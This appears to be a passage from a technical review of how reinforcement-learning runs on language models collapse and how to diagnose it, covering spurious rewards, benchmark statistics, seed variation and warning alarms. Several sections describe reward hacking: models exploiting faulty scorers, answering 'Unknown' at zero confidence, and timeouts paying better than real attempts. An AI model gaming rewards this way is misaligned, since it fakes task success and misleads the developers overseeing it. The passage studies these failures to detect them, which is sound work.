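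*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards activates a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. This would explain why Qwen needed training to produce the answers even if it had already memorised them. The paper's first evidence is a change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text more easily. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

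The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. They could also strengthen or weaken the gain by scaling certain neurons in this region.

This is good evidence of where in the network the gain arises, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from memory. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this would also happen if the model had only learned to present its answers better. They also used Minerva Math as a contaminated benchmark because its scores had shifted so much, although Qwen could complete almost none of its truncated problems. On LiveMathBench, which they consider clean, the model improved on the same questions whether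 the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this to format and existing ability, which may also explain part of the MATH-500 gain.

### The same rollouts, different checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the rollouts from that of the model trained on them. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated rollouts for synthetic grade-school problems. Both were then trained for 500 updates on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

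| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts, so the difference can't be due to which answers earned reward. Mao and colleagues conclude that the checkpoint had skills it was not yet using. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were synthetic.

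The gains were uneven across runs, which the averages don't show. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint's gains over 16 runs total about 72 points, of which the best run contributed 66.5. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The comparison is sounder with the later checkpoint's rollouts, where the 15 runs other than the best still gained nearly 12 points on average.

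In another test, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, even though the training data contained no maths problems. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Someone diagnosing a collapse can leave it unresolved and measure how much more accuracy rises than it would with a random reward. That difference is 13.5 of the 30.2 points gained on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.7 of 29.1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Shao and colleagues' runs. If a run with a suspect scorer gains 15 points on MATH-500 and then loses them, the gain is not evidence that the scorer ever rewarded sound reasoning.

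### How large a fall has to be

If a model answers each of n problems once and its accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of accuracy is 9.1 points for a model that scores 50% on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, and 2.0 points for one that scores 70% on MATH-500. A 10-point drop is therefore unremarkable on AIME, where it amounts to three problems, but almost certainly real on MATH-500.

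Sampling several answers per problem removes only part of the error. Suppose a model solves 15 of a benchmark's 30 problems 90% of the time and the other 15 only 10% of the time. Going from one answer per problem to 32 lowers the standard error from 9.1 to 7.4 points, and no amount of sampling brings it below 7.3. The remaining error comes from having only 30 problems, since another 30 might have been easier or harder.

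Comparing two checkpoints on the same problems removes most of this second part, because both face the same mix. In the example, randomness in sampling contributes 5.5 points of error to each score with one answer per problem and 1.0 point with 32 answers. But a real change on these problems may not hold for others. If six problems drop by 50 points each and the rest stay the same, the average falls by 10 points. As an estimate of the change on similar problems in general, that drop has a standard error of 3.7 points.

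Picking the highest score as the peak also exaggerates the fall that follows. If a developer scores the model in the example twenty times during training, with one answer per problem each time, the best score will on average be about ten points too high even if the model never changes, and the curve will appear to rise and fall back. With 32 answers per problem, this error shrinks to about two points. It is safer to choose the peak on one set of problems and measure the fall from it on another.

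A small test set can mislead. Wang validated models on 32 household tasks, with a standard error of about 8.8 points. Without the prediction reward, the largest model averaged 32.8% over its last six validations, compared with 49.5% for a smaller model, but the two scored about the same on the separate 140-task test. Wang attributes most of the discrepancy to the small validation set.

### Why one run is not enough

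Measuring one run's score more precisely does not show how much scores vary between runs. Of the three runs in which Wang used supervised prediction training on the largest model, two ended at zero, and the third scored 85.0% on the 140 tasks.

This matters most when a developer tests a remedy. Wang ran two milder variants of this training once each, and neither run collapsed. If the variants had made no difference and each run still had a two-thirds chance of collapse, there would have been an 11% chance of neither collapsing. A third run without a collapse would have lowered that to 4%. For a recipe that collapses only half the time, it would take five runs in a row without a collapse to get below 5%.

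### Altered problems and harder problems

A benchmark that resembles the training problems can hide a loss of ability. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to solve GSM8K problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. An interpreter ran each program and checked the result. They trained and tested one model with a worked example in the prompt and another without one.

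The next benchmark is GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with different numbers and details. Its harder versions also add one or two clauses to each problem. The table gives pass@4.

| Test | Before training | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no example | 63.7% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Two extra clauses, no example | 29.8% | 33.6% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| GSM8K, with example | 81.4% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
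| One extra clause, with example | 75.4% | 57.8% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Two extra clauses, with example | 58.8% | 39.8% | 20.5% | 20.1% |

The run without an example finished three points higher on GSM8K than it started but lost a third of its accuracy on the altered problems, so testing on GSM8K alone would have missed the decline. With an example, accuracy fell on all three tests, with relative drops of 17% on GSM8K and 66% on the problems with two extra clauses. The two models ended with almost the same scores, so the example, which had originally added 18 to 29 points, no longer gave any advantage.

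These results fit a model that has memorised patterns for GSM8K problems, but they could also come from a model that has become slightly less reliable at every step. The altered problems take more steps, and such a model would lose the most accuracy on the longest ones. Testing on problems with new numbers and no extra clauses would distinguish between the two explanations.

The outputs had also become shorter. Pennino and colleagues blame the KL penalty for holding the policy too close to its starting point. But when they kept the penalty and added a reward for reasoning of about 90 to 130 tokens, final accuracy with an example and two extra clauses rose from 20.1% to 67.9%. Removing the penalty as well raised it only to 71.7%. Without an example, removing the penalty helped much more, raising accuracy from 43.3% to 67.3%. The short outputs therefore seem to have been an important part of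 the problem, whatever caused them.

Averages can also hide a fall that affects only hard problems. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence in each answer. One of their rewards was 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a right answer and −2c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a model is right with probability p and states c = p, its average reward is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model would get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for which the reward is 0.

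On questions with missing source material, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this scheme was less accurate than one trained with a plain correctness reward: 53.0% versus 62.7% on easy questions, 23.2% versus 42.5% on medium ones and 9.6% versus 21.0% on hard ones. Accuracy fell to practically zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so a developer who tested only on the second set would have missed the failure. Some outputs from models trained on rewards of this type were just "Unknown" with zero confidence.

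Pennino and colleagues' reward created a similar incentive. A program that ran and gave a wrong result received −1, but one that timed out received only −0.1. If the policy's chance of solving a problem is below 45%, a program that never finishes has a higher expected reward than a serious attempt. Counting timeouts during training would show whether the policy had learned to exploit this difference.

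A good test set includes the original problems, altered versions of the same difficulty, harder versions, and some problems published after the model's training data ends. Scores should be broken down by difficulty. Repeating the run with another model family also helps, because a scorer's weakness may go unnoticed until a policy exploits it. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a faulty scorer even after researchers primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

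### How early the warning signals came

Wang's alarm for collapse goes off when an agent's entropy has declined, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs and tested the alarm on three others. It went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before they collapsed, and at most once among eleven healthy runs.

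Entropy alone would have been a misleading sign of collapse, because one healthy agent's entropy fell to 0.04 and its success rate then climbed to between 59% and 87%. The combined rule made three detections out of three and gave one false alarm in eleven, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 37% and its true false-alarm rate as high as 36% (both are 95% limits). The rule also depends on the prediction reward. It was not designed to catch collapses in which episodes do not stretch to the maximum length, as happened in one of the supervised runs.

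A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If one run in ten collapses, and the alarm catches every collapse but also goes off in 9% of healthy runs, nearly half of all alarms will be false. An alarm is therefore a good reason to save a checkpoint and look closer, but not to abandon the run.

Other warning signs appeared closer to the collapse. In Cheng and colleagues' run, the first repetitive "correct" outputs appeared four steps before the collapse. In the single-problem geometry run, output length dropped before accuracy did. The Model Collapse Step can be used to compare starting models, but not to detect an approaching collapse during a run.

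Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, look for a signal in the model's parameters. They find the eight strongest input and output directions of each pretrained weight matrix and measure how much more of each update falls along them than would be expected of a random update. The overlap is usually small. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 93.8% of the update lies outside these directions. Brief spikes in overlap often came before validation accuracy declined.

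They call this link correlational, but they also tested it directly. They took one update from a tool-use run and enlarged the overlapping part while keeping the update's total size fixed. Accuracy fell further the more they enlarged that part, and removing it raised accuracy above the original 56.9%. Enlarging the update along random directions did much less damage. This supports the view that overlap causes harm, though its usefulness as a warning also depends on how many spikes are not followed by a decline.

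Ghosh and colleagues compare progress on training and held-out problems. They rescale each reward curve to run from 0 at its start to 1 at its plateau, then plot held-out progress against training progress. If held-out progress lags, the curve bends below the diagonal. With four rollouts per problem, two of their three models showed this lag, and with sixteen the lag was smaller.

The method works better for reviewing a run than for monitoring it, because the plateau is known only once training is nearly over. The fitted curve rises towards a plateau and stays there, so it cannot describe a collapse. The formula also fitted the held-out curves of some runs poorly, including the two lagging runs, partly because the researchers evaluated only every 100 steps.

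### From a falling curve to an experiment

The cheapest checks come first in the following order, and each narrows the choice of what to check next.

1. Rescore several saved checkpoints on the same held-out problems, with many answers per problem, a trusted checker and a second prompt format. If the fall disappears, it was noise, a checker fault or a formatting problem.
2. Compare training reward with validation accuracy. If reward stays high while accuracy falls, suspect the scorer or habits that pay only on the training problems. If both fall, check how many groups have identical rewards.
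3. Plot output length, the share of outputs that hit the length limit, and repetition, separately for rewarded and unrewarded outputs. An average over all outputs can hide the moment when bad ones begin to earn reward.
4. Plot entropy, but only alongside the other measures.
5. Compare each token's probability in the sampling and training software. Look at the largest gaps as well as the average.
6. Read rewarded outputs from just before the fall and from a comparable stable run, without knowing which is which. To detect a rise in some flaw from 30% to 50% of rewarded outputs with 80% reliability, a reader needs about 93 outputs from each run.

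These checks can suggest a cause, and an experiment can then test it. The researcher restarts from a checkpoint saved before the first sign of trouble and runs two sets of branches, one unchanged and one with a single alteration:

| What the logs show | Alteration to test |
|---|---|
| Reward high, accuracy falling, bad outputs passing | A stricter or better scorer |
| One answer or stock phrase spreading across problems | No reinforcement for those tokens |
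| Rewarded outputs getting shorter | Equal weight for short and long outputs |
| Accuracy falling mainly on hard problems | A reward under which giving up never pays |
| Large gaps between sampling and training probabilities | A correction for the mismatch, or matching precision |
| Nearly all groups failing | Easier problems or demonstrations |

Both the unchanged and the altered branches need to be run with several random seeds. If all three unchanged branches collapse and none of the three altered ones do, chance alone would divide the collapses that way one time in 20, or one time in 70 with four branches of each kind. If the unchanged branches don't collapse either, the original collapse depended on something particular to that run, and the altered branches' survival doesn't help identify its cause.
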